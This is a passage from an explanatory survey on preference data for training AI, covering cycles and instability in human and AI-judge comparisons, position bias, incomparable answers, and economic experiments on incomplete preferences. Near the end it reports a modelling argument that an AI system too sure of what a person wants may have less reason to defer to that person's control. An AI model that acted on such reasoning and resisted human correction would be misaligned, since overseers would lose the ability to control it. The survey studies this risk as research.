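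Participants stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three comparisons that nearly everyone answered the same way, and 86% to 88% of the time on three that divided people. The same people used the same interface for both kinds, so general carelessness can't explain the difference. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so most of the changes between sessions were probably not slips that they would have noticed right away.

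In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Their choices were most stable when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and less stable when the characteristics were evenly split. Choices were also less stable when participants took longer to decide. This fits Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' finding that slow choices are more likely to be mistakes, but slow choices could also reflect a real conflict.

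These rates aren't directly comparable with the 68% for AI answers, because Keswani and colleagues counted how often people matched their own most common choice. Someone who departs from their usual choice 20% of the time will pick the same side twice 68% of the time, so the least stable kidney choices were about as unstable as the comparisons of AI answers. The kidney figures also slightly understate the noise, because over six repetitions even someone who tossed a coin would match their most common choice 66% of the time on average.

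Some participants may have changed their answers because they changed their minds. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each characteristic. The most stable participants came to rely more on the characteristic they considered most important. Among the least stable, the weights shifted considerably between sessions. Either pattern could come from reflection or fatigue, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. A developer should probably follow a considered change of mind but ignore one caused by fatigue. Bradley–Terry models trained on each person's own choices were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable.

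People can also give steady judgments about AI answers when the question is clear. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, without saying which was better. Their ratings were highly stable when they rated the same pair again in reverse order after a long delay. Reading long answers is therefore probably not the main source of instability. Deciding which answer is better is harder because people have to weigh different qualities against each other.

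### No category for incomparable answers

Ghafouri and colleagues' categories don't include incomparability. In their formal model, an annotator prefers the first option, prefers the second, or has no preference, which they define as a non-attitude. Someone who has thought carefully about two answers and finds them incomparable or exactly equal would therefore count as having no view.

Many such cases would probably be classified as constructed preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues use that category when an answer is good by one legitimate standard and bad by another, as with the neutral reply about Kanye West. They suggest that the rating depends on which standard the annotator happens to have in mind. Even if they are right, this doesn't explain why the annotator has no settled way of combining the two standards. The annotator may not have thought about it enough, in which case reflection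 or a clearer question would help. Or balance and frankness may have no common measure, in which case even long reflection could fail to produce a single rating.

The kidney studies leave the same question open. People change their answers most often when each patient is better in several respects, which is also when the patients are most likely to be incomparable. But someone with one consistent standard who found the two patients almost equal would also waver. Repeating the question shows how often people change their answers but not why, so researchers need other tests to separate conflicting standards from noise. Until they run those tests, developers who discard unstable answers as noise risk removing the cases in which people's values conflict.

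## Cycles in the judgments of AI models that label preference data

Researchers can have a language model compare every pair of answers thousands of times at little cost, so cycles are much easier to count in its judgments than in a person's. Language models also produce much of today's preference data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human annotator and picks the better of two answers, which is faster and cheaper than hiring people. According to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), developers also use these "AI judges" to supervise search and reasoning.

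A developer who fits scores to an AI judge's verdicts needs to know whether those verdicts contain cycles, but such cycles are evidence about the judge, not about people. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. They report cycle rates of 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% for three AI judges, GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Gemini 2.5, but did not test the human labels for cycles.

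Testing most of those labels for cycles would have been pointless. More than nine in ten come from sites such as Reddit and mark a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Each comment has a single score, so these labels can't form a cycle. The same caution applies to the cyclic datasets that researchers have built from UltraFeedback, because its ratings come from an AI model.

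### Position bias and close calls

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks language models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed opponent. Using a single opponent is reliable only if the judge's preferences are transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took models three at a time and had a judge compare each pair's answers to the same instruction. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities the judge gave each choice.

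GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed a cycle on about 4% of instructions when the three models it compared were far apart in quality, and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of instructions regardless of the gap in quality, close to the 25% expected if each comparison were decided by a coin toss.

GPT-3.5-Turbo did so badly mainly because of position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first (or second). On more than 96% of instructions, it changed at least one of its three verdicts when the answers swapped places. Suppose a judge can't tell three answers apart and always picks the first one shown. If A appears before B, B before C, and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle. If A appears before C instead, the verdicts form a consistent ranking, so position bias can also make a judge look more consistent than it is.

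Judging each pair of answers in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained even on instructions where swapping the answers never changed the model's verdict, so position bias isn't the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more cycles, which also suggests another cause. Xu and colleagues propose that a judge's criteria can produce cycles when answers are similar in quality.

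Across 20 models, GPT-4-Turbo's average verdicts contained no cycle in which model A beat model B, B beat C, and C beat A. The product rule did fail slightly. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, which beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. Under the rule, GPT-4-Turbo's answers should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they did so 72% of the time. Such discrepancies made the rankings depend on which model the researchers chose as the fixed opponent, and only a fifth of the models kept the same rank with every opponent.

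Xu and colleagues then compared every model with every other in a round-robin and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. After a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Kendall's correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%, so the ranking disagreed with Arena's on 13 of the 190 pairs of models, down from 17. This small gain came from fitting the scores to more comparisons, while still giving each model a single score.

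Many apparent failures of transitivity are compatible with a single score. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six AI judges compare school texts and student essays in both orders, and counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped when the order changed. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge. In 4% to 29% of triples, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. A judge that misses small differences will produce this pattern. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1.4 and 0.8, and the judge only detects gaps of at least 1, it will rank A above C and tie the other two pairs. However, counting flips as ties also hides some cycles, because a single flipped verdict stops a triple from counting as cyclic.

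### Several orders inside one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), Chawla, Thompson and Young offer another explanation for the remaining cycles. They propose that a language model has several internally consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. This applies the mixture model of human choice to language models. They suggest that the different rankings come from the many authors and annotators who produced the training data.

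They had seven openly available models compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people to sacrifice in a self-driving car dilemma, US cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings. Their model of the choices is

P(A beats B) = Σ π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))],

where the sum runs over up to five rankings, π_k is how often the language model uses ranking k, r_k gives the scores in that ranking, and α_k is the chance that it picks at random instead. With only one ranking and no random picks, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

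Chawla and colleagues first tested whether noise around one set of scores could explain the data. If it could, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's win rate against C should be at least the higher of those two win rates. The language models broke this condition more often than chance would explain in nearly every case, even with the wording and order held fixed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the earlier example with win rates of 51%, 99% and 51% breaks the condition without a cycle. The near-copy effect from Chatbot Arena would also break it, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this kind of correlated noise from a mixture of rankings.

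The mixture predicted new pairs at least as well as a single set of scores in most cases. The largest gains were on the car dilemmas and on half-lives. Several rankings might reflect several moral outlooks on the dilemmas, but not on half-lives, which are matters of fact. Four of the seven models also needed about two or more rankings for city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in its main one. A city's population is also a matter of fact, so this disagreement isn't evidence of conflicting values. Chawla and colleagues call it "structured confusion" and speak of plural values only for jokes and moral dilemmas. But confusion and plural values produce the same statistical pattern, so a good fit can't show which one explains a model's judgments.

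### Seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran a stricter test on GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4. They showed each model pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven moral principles, and asked which was worse. The descriptions came in six groups of seven, from the most severe to the mildest. Each model judged all 21 pairs in a group, in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each choice directly from the model's output, so there was no sampling error. This required switching off step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

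In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking of the principles matched every majority choice. The other 24 sets contained 39 cyclic triples, about 2% of all triples in the study. The table shows how many of the 39 involved each principle.

| Principle | Example of a violation | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional care | A boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog | 25 |
| Authority | A staff member talks over the mayor's speech | 22 |
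| Fairness | A student copies a classmate's exam answers | 22 |
| Loyalty | A former general says he would never buy an American product | 18 |
| Liberty | A man forbids his wife to wear clothes he hasn't approved | 15 |
| Sanctity | A morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body | 13 |
| Physical care | A boy throws rocks at grazing cows | 2 |

Physical care probably appears so rarely because the models usually put it at or near the top, so few of its comparisons were close. The counts may reflect particular sentences more than principles, since each group had only one sentence per principle and some sentences were worse than others. In the clearest case, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both produced a cycle among the bulldog, the mayor and the general. Each did so in both orders, so position bias is an unlikely cause.

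Elsewhere, swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases. In one group, Grok ranked physical care first in one order and second to last in the other.

Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture of rankings fits exactly, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chawla and colleagues, who tested which model predicts best. Uneven error rates can make choices fail the exact test, as Birnbaum pointed out about human choices. A few sets failed it even though the AI model followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

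Pooling may also explain part of the difference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture. For three of those four, the averaged ranking appeared in none of the individual sets. Chawla and colleagues pooled wordings and orders in their main analysis, which makes a mixture more likely to fit.

### Deleting cycles or modelling them

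A developer who trains on an AI judge's verdicts can remove the cycles first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this during reinforcement learning in *Taming the Judge*. The judge compares every pair among several answers to a prompt, and an algorithm deletes as few verdicts as possible to break every cycle. Each answer's reward is then its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, rescaled within that group of answers.

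Suppose A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Deleting the last verdict leaves the order A, B, C, D. The method treats D's win over A as a mistake, which is reasonable because it contradicts the other verdicts. But if there are only three answers and they form a cycle, deleting any one verdict removes the cycle, and there is no reason to prefer one deletion over another. The three answers have the same reward before the deletion, but afterwards one is ranked first and another last, depending on which verdict was arbitrarily deleted.

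The judges produced cycles in an average of 4.9% of sets of four answers, and in up to 6.7%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the deletions scored 52.7 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 51.2 using plain win rates and 51.6 when the algorithm broke cycles at random. These are the best scores from any point in two training runs, so luck could account for part of the gain. With a smaller model, plain win rates did slightly better on a writing benchmark.

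Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found no consistent benefit from a similar repair. Four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents, and 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic in their coherence judgments. Removing the cycles brought the ranking of the eight summarising systems closer to the human ranking for one judge, moved it further away for another, and made no difference for the other two. Each change was a single pair of systems swapping places, so the test was too small to show whether the repair helps.

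Deletion assumes that there is one correct order and that each cycle contains a mistake. This is true for city populations but only an assumption for jokes or moral dilemmas, and one result in *Taming the Judge* fits it poorly. Among four versions of the judge's instructions, the more accurate ones produced more cycles. The judge was right 76.8% of the time with the least accurate version and 85.7% with the most accurate, but the share of sets with cycles rose from 2.3% to 6.7%. If cycles were simply mistakes, we would expect the opposite. The less accurate instructions may have produced fewer cycles because they led to more ties, which the method leaves out, or to a crude but consistent standard such as length.

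Developers who model a cycle assume that it contains information worth keeping. A sensible first check is to repeat the comparisons in both orders and with several wordings, because a cycle that disappears was probably noise or position bias. If the cycle persists, it has a systematic cause, but that cause may be an error, as in the Denver example. Developers need an outside standard, such as known facts or new human judgments, to tell whether a persistent cycle should influence training.

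### AI cycles and human values

Cycles in AI judges' choices are a poor guide to cycles in people's choices, even when both face the same options. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the kind of gambles that Tversky designed to produce cycles. It found substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity in one of 300 tests, and against the triangle inequality in ten. Both rates are far below the 40% and 26% that Ranyard and colleagues found among unscreened people. The models weren't necessarily more rational, since a model that picks at random also passes both tests.

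With moral judgments, AI models appear more prone to cycles than people. Wasson and colleagues report that people's judgments were consistent with transitivity in the 2025 study by Regenwetter and others on which they based their test of the models. The models' moral cycles are therefore not a sign that people find these principles impossible to rank.

An AI judge can also be more consistent than the people it replaces. On the car dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues needed three rankings to describe the human choices. The largest, with 59% of the weight, tended to protect children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, tended to protect doctors and executives. A single ranking described the choices of Gemma 4 31B, a recent Google model, and it resembled the largest human one. Training data labelled by such a model would contain few cycles and fit a single score well, but only because it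 would leave out the minority's views.

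## How incomparable answers would show up in forced comparisons

An annotator who has to pick a winner will choose one even when they find the two answers incomparable. That choice looks like any other comparison, so finding no cycles in someone's comparisons doesn't show that the person can rank every answer. Researchers have to ask a different question to find the incomparable pairs.

### Goods with no common measure

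Raz set out his account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he called incomparable options "incommensurable". He did not think people who face such options are missing a fact. He also argued that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something, since a person who would name a price for a friendship lacks the attitude that friendship requires.

The natural law philosophers John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle made the related claim in 1987 that basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure before someone chooses between them. They argued that if one option offered everything good about another and more, the other would lose its appeal and there would be no choice left to make. Once someone has chosen, for instance to put family before career, they can use that commitment to rank later options. But people sometimes choose what they believe is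 worse, such as another cigarette, so a common measure might not eliminate choice.

If they are right, annotation guidelines both clarify the task and impose an order on answers that had none. A guideline that puts honesty before kindness makes a frank answer and a kind one comparable, but that order reflects a decision by whoever wrote the guideline.

Two options can be comparable even when the goods they offer have no common measure. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option has something the other lacks, but the choice is easy. We should therefore expect incomparability mainly between answers of roughly similar merit that are good in different ways.

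### Gaps instead of cycles

Wang uses a model by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which a person may reasonably rank the options in more than one way. One option is better than another only if it ranks higher in every permissible ranking. If the rankings conflict, the two options are incomparable.

This relation can't form a cycle, even if a person finds many pairs of answers incomparable. If A is ahead of B in every permissible ranking, and B is ahead of C in every one, then A is also ahead of C in every one. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) likewise defines incomparability within a transitive relation.

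Forcing the person to choose can create cycles anyway. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) discusses three options with the scores below, treated here as ratings of three AI answers.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose an annotator considers one answer better than another if it scores higher on at least two of the three qualities, unless it scores 2 or more points lower on the third. No answer then counts as better than another, so the annotator finds all three incomparable. A scores higher than B on accuracy and warmth, for example, but is 2 points less clear.

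If the annotation tool requires a winner, the annotator might pick the response that is better on more qualities, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Or the annotator might go by whichever quality differs most, which is clarity for A and B, warmth for B and C, and accuracy for A and C. This produces the reverse cycle. Either habit could give the same answers every time, so when the questions were repeated, the annotator would appear to have a firm cyclic preference.

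If the annotator instead chooses at random on each pair, a quarter of such triples will be cyclic, the same share that careless clicking produces. If the annotator decides on one standard and keeps to it, there will be no cycles. Incomparable answers can therefore produce many cycles or none in forced comparisons.

### Slightly improving one answer

Researchers can run the small-improvement test on annotators. They would first find two answers, A and B, that one person chooses equally often over many repeated comparisons. They would then make a slightly better version of A, called A+, perhaps by correcting a small mistake. If the person reliably prefers A+ to A but still chooses A+ and B equally often, then A and B were not equally good.

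Comparing A+ directly with A is essential because someone who overlooks small differences can tie A with B and B with A+ even when all three have a place on one scale. The AI judges that tied neighbouring school essays showed this. Overlooked differences are a less plausible explanation for the ties if the same person notices that A+ is better when it is next to A.

Suppose A+, an improved version of A, beats A 90% of the time, and A beats B 50% of the time. These figures and the predictions below are hypothetical. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A and B have equal scores, and the score of A+ is higher by log 9, or 2.20, so A+ should also beat B 90% of the time. If the improvement has no effect on how the annotator chooses between A and B, A+ will beat B only about 50% of the time.

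A result between 50% and 90% is harder to interpret, because near-copies are easier to tell apart than unrelated answers. On Chatbot Arena, votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as a single score predicted. If the same multiplier applied to A+ and A, the true gap between their scores would be 2.20/1.37, or 1.60, and A+ would beat B 83% of the time. The Arena figure comes from versions of one model, not edits of one answer, so it only illustrates the size of the effect.

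Two versions of one answer may well have more in common than two versions of a language model. In the model of correlated noise described earlier, with A and B unrelated, the chance that A+ beats B is

Φ(1.28 × √(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the random parts of the annotator's reactions to A and A+, and 1.28 is the value at which Φ equals 90%.

| Assumption | A+ beats B |
|---|---|
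| Bradley–Terry | 90% |
| Bradley–Terry with Arena's multiplier | 83% |
| Correlated noise, ρ = 0.9 | 66% |
| Correlated noise, ρ = 0.99 | 55% |
| Complete insensitivity | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.99, one underlying score per answer gives almost the same result as incomparability, so a single small improvement can't distinguish between them.

Researchers could learn more by improving A in steps and recording how often each version beats B. If there is one score with correlated noise, the win rate should start to rise at the first step. Lederman points out that people who accept incomparability usually think a large enough improvement ends it, so if A and B are incomparable, the win rate may stay flat over several steps and then rise. This difference will be less clear if the annotator wavers between many standards, because each standard would switch to A at a different step.

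Researchers also have to run the test on individuals. If half of a group firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, correcting a small mistake in A will change few minds. The group will still split evenly, although nobody in it finds the answers incomparable.

### Four explanations and what they predict

The table shows the typical pattern under each explanation when researchers collect more than a single forced choice. The improvement column is for two answers that are each chosen half the time, and the last column is for an option to let chance decide.

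| Explanation | Repeating a pair with the same person | Slightly improving one answer | Offering a "cannot compare" button | Offering to randomise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around one order | Choices change, mostly on close pairs | The improved answer usually wins | Few people use it | Nobody has a reason to pay for it |
| Disagreement between people | Each person repeats their choice | The group stays nearly evenly split | Few people use it | Nobody has a reason to pay for it |
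| Cyclic preference in one person | The person repeats the whole cycle | The test doesn't apply, because each pair has a clear winner | Few people use it | Nobody has a reason to pay for it |
| Incomparability | Choices may change, or the person may stick to an earlier choice | Little changes until the improvement is large | Many people use it on hard pairs | Some people accept, and may even pay |

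Repeating a comparison is the least useful of these tests for finding incomparability, because an annotator who can't rank two answers may choose one, remember the choice and stick to it. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle would expect the same of someone who has made a commitment.

A "cannot compare" button also needs a separate "equally good" button, because exact ties may be common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose one or more items from menus of gift cards. Anyone who chose everything on a menu would get a random item from it, so people with a favourite had a reason to choose only that item. Participants still chose both items on 16% of the two-item menus. Of the 100 people whose choices came close to a consistent order, 83 had at least one tie in that order. Some of those ties may be cases of incomparability, since a person who can't rank two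 gift cards might also choose both.

### Experiments that let people avoid choosing

Economists have tried several ways of letting people show that they have no preference. All use real rewards, because people who just want to finish quickly may press a "no preference" button if it has no consequences for them.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount to a later session, at a small cost. Someone who prefers one option, or finds the two exactly equal, shouldn't pay to wait. Enough people paid that Danan and Ziegelmeyer called preferences "significantly incomplete". In *Are preferences incomplete?*, a related experiment with menus of lotteries, two-thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness, and the average measure of incompleteness was about 17%.

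But people may also postpone because they expect to learn something or like to keep their options open. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), in which people paid half a pound or half a euro to defer, adds that some may have a favourite option but find it too much effort to work out which it is.

#### Delegating the choice to chance

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) used two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Participants could win €15 by drawing their chosen colour. They knew the mix of colours in one urn but not in the other. Over 21 decisions, the chance of winning from the known urn fell from 100% to 0% in steps of 5 percentage points, while the unknown urn stayed the same. Participants could pick either urn or a middle option, "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case the urn was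 chosen by a fair random draw.

Someone who treats the unknown urn as equivalent to some definite chance of winning should choose the middle option at most once, because each step makes the known urn clearly worse. But 48% chose it at least twice, most of them in consecutive decisions. This is a small-improvement test in reverse, since a 5-point change didn't produce a preference. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, only 10% chose the middle option more than once, whereas general carelessness would have affected both versions.

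The samples were small, with 35 and 40 people left after Cettolin and Riedl excluded those who made plainly bad choices. The contrast also suggests that the participants' difficulty came from not knowing the odds rather than from a conflict between goods. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, a later paper by Cettolin and Riedl, describes the pattern as ruling out complete preferences only under the further assumption of certainty independence, which means that mixing two options with the same sure payment never changes their order.

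In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015 manuscript, published 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether people change their answers on purpose. They asked 80 students to choose between lotteries with four equally likely payouts. One lottery was clearly better in some pairs, but neither was in the hard pairs. For example, one hard pair had a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and another paying 16, 16, 94 or 94.

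When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of students changed their answer to at least one question. When the same question came three times in a row, and the students knew it would, 71% still did. The changes occurred almost entirely on hard pairs. In a questionnaire, most of those who had switched said they did so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. At another point, students could pay one token, worth five cents, to have a coin decide. Of the 80 students, 29% did so at least once, mostly on hard pairs.

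People may change their answers deliberately, which is a problem for methods that treat every change within a short session as an error, as Birnbaum's true-and-error model does. A student offered the same two lotteries three times may want to pick one twice and the other once. An annotator who sees the same two good answers several times could likewise choose to split their votes.

Still, a wish to randomise doesn't prove that someone can't rank the options. A person with complete preferences may prefer a mixture to either option alone, or want to avoid feeling responsible for a bad result. Exact indifference is a poor explanation for switching, because whether students switched was only weakly related to how close the two lotteries were in expected value.

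#### How wide the gap can be

Agranov and Ortoleva later measured how large an improvement people need before they stop randomising (*Ranges of Randomization*, 2023). One question compared a lottery with equal chances of paying $20 or nothing to a sure amount that rose from row to row. In each row, participants chose a number from 0 to 10 that set their chance of getting the sure amount.

Participants typically randomised between the lottery and every sure amount from $5.30 to $11.90. Although $11.90 is clearly better than $5.30, neither amount led them to choose outright between the money and the lottery. About three-quarters of participants had such a range in at least two of three questions, and 21% never had one. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a graded small-improvement test. The result fits incomparability well, but it also fits people who have complete preferences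 and like to randomise.

#### Skipping a question

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) avoided randomisation. More than 1,300 online participants compared gambles such as $2 if a dictionary's word of the day was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. They could prefer either gamble, call the two equal, or say they didn't know how to rank them. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, then paid them based on the choice the estimate predicted they would make in a question they never saw. Participants therefore had a reason to answer when they had a preference, and to say they didn't know when an answer would distort the estimate.

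In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they couldn't rank two gambles, but only about 3% of comparisons got this answer. These answers were the slowest and tended to involve gambles that were far apart, which suggests that people were not just reporting near-ties. Uncertainty about the odds was not the main cause, since the same share of people said they couldn't rank some gambles when Nielsen and Rigotti told them the exact probabilities. When the options were more complex and ambiguous, the share rose from 39% to 76%.

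When the same people answered the questions under forced choice, they violated transitivity far more often, and incomparability and indifference together could explain about a third of the violations. This is direct evidence that requiring a winner can create apparent inconsistency, but the other two-thirds need another explanation. The result also doesn't separate the effect of incomparability from that of indifference, since the forced version removed both options.

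Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that many gaps go unreported. In the free version, 95% of people stated at least one clear preference that they reversed under forced choice, and these reversals were most common on the questions that other people skipped. Ordinary errors could also cause many of the reversals, so the 95% is a much weaker measure of incomparability than the 39%.

AI answers are more complex than these gambles, so annotators would probably skip more than 3% of comparisons. The prizes in the gambles were all sums of money. If people have gaps in their preferences even there, they may be unable to compare some answers because they haven't settled how much risk, detail or bluntness they like, rather than because the answers involve goods with no common measure, like friendship and knowledge.

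### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Suppose an annotator passes the small-improvement test and says that neither answer is better. Philosophers still disagree about what this means.

One answer may be better although the annotator can't tell which. If so, a single score exists, and developers need more time, better information or more expert annotators to find it. This explanation is convincing when two medical answers differ on a disputed fact, but less so when the facts are settled. Wang discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang argues that the student could have found neither choice better even if he had known exactly how much each would achieve. Those who attribute the difficulty to ignorance reply that he might still not have known how much each achievement mattered, and choices alone can't rule this out.

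"Better" may instead be vague. In a 1997 essay, the philosopher John Broome compared one option with a series of others that improve in small steps. The early ones are clearly worse than it and the late ones clearly better, but between them there may be a zone where it is neither true nor false that they are better. Broome argued that if there is such a zone, no option in the series is definitely incomparable with the original. On this view, the annotator's answers are uneven because "better" is vague. Developers could then set a cutoff by defining "better" more precisely, though several cutoffs would be equally defensible.

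The philosopher Ruth Chang proposed a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Her example compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so a composer and a sculptor can be compared. If we improve the sculptor in small steps until he reaches Michelangelo's level, it would be strange for one of those steps to make the comparison impossible. Chang concluded that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though neither is better and they aren't equal. Someone who rejects parity can reply that the small steps lead gradually into vagueness.

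All these views allow A+ to be better than A without being clearly better than B, so the small-improvement test can't distinguish between them. The wording of an annotation button could still matter. A person who accepts Chang's view would reject a button labelled "cannot compare", because they have compared the answers. The label "Neither is better, and they are not equal" would fit more of the views.

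If one answer is better but people don't know which, a single score for each answer is still the right target for a reward model, and the problem is poor data. If the answers are incomparable, on a par, or within a vague zone, single scores can't fully describe the judgment, even with perfect data.

### Letting annotators record a gap

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, complain that annotators normally have no way to say that they find two answers incomparable. They prove that a person forced to choose between such answers may look irrational, because the person can reverse the choice later. In their models of AI systems that decide whether to defer to people, a system that is too sure of what a person wants, and considers that person irrational, has less reason to accept the person's control.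 Mistaking incomparability for error could therefore make an AI system less likely to defer to people, as well as making a reward model less accurate.

Several datasets give annotators more than two options, but a developer couldn't identify incomparable answers from the resulting labels. The scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has "about the same" in the middle and no option for incomparable answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes "neither response is valid", which its instructions reserve for answers so bad that choosing a winner is pointless. The labels in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) include a tie and "both bad / cannot judge", which combines wrong answers with items that annotators can't assess reliably.

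Adding a button for incomparable answers may not be enough, because people use such options very differently. In the expert comparisons of visual quality in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one annotator never declared a tie, while another declared one in 25.7% of comparisons. Wang doubts that ordinary annotators could reliably distinguish incomparability from uncertainty or indifference, and warns that relying on a few trained experts would make the data less representative. Agranov and Ortoleva note that participants in an earlier experiment rarely randomised when the option was labelled "I am not sure what to choose", possibly because of the wording.

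Nielsen and Rigotti's results are more encouraging. Their participants had no philosophical training, yet they used "equal" and "don't know how to rank" in different ways. Annotators could use the same two options on a sample of pairs, and researchers could check the answers by improving one of the two responses and asking again. Cailloux and Destercke cite a 2012 study outside AI that also let people state incomparability explicitly.

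Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked people to judge each answer separately instead of comparing answers. Twenty Malaysian participants marked AI answers as acceptable or not, with three answers to each of 107 prompts and three people judging each prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Chua and colleagues argue that forced choice may manufacture agreement, since it always yields a winner.

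Their warning is reasonable, but the 79% is weak evidence of incomparability. Two answers can both be acceptable even when one is clearly better. Participants also accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted each answer independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers by chance. A reward model also doesn't have to discard the runner-up, because it can give both answers high scores. The loss that Chua and colleagues describe occurs when a developer keeps only the winner.

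Developers who did record incomparability would need a way to train on it. Counting an incomparable pair as half a win for each answer would push the two scores together. The reward model would then treat the pair as a tie and predict that any small improvement to one answer would make it the better one, which the small-improvement test contradicts. Leaving the pair out of the data would avoid training the model to treat it as a tie, but the model would still score both answers based on other comparisons.

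Wang suggests using several reward models that give different weights to the same goals, and calling a choice hard when their rankings differ. Suppose answer A scores 8 for frankness and 4 for kindness, while B scores 4 and 8. A model that weights frankness at 60% gives A 6.4 and B 5.6. A model that weights it at 40% reverses the scores. Raising A's frankness to 8.5 doesn't change either ranking, so the pair passes the small-improvement test. Both models would score A higher only if its frankness rose above 10.

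Wang presents this as a concept and has not tested it. Developers would have to decide which weights are permissible, and a wide enough range would make almost every pair incomparable. The method would also miss most exact ties, because two different answers that tie under one set of weights will usually not tie under another. The models must also differ only in their weights, because reward models trained separately on limited data disagree when they have learned too little, and a developer could mistake that ignorance for incomparability.

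## The general preference model: scoring pairs instead of answers

A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't represent a cycle. A preference model's score depends on both answers being compared. The simplest kind is a language model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts which answer people will prefer. In principle it can learn any pattern of preferences, but its prediction may change with the order of the answers. It is also slow, because comparing every pair among 100 answers means running the model at least 4,950 times.

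*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the general preference model, which avoids these drawbacks. The model reads each answer separately, as a reward model does, but describes it with several numbers instead of one. A fixed formula then compares the two descriptions.

### From two answers to a probability

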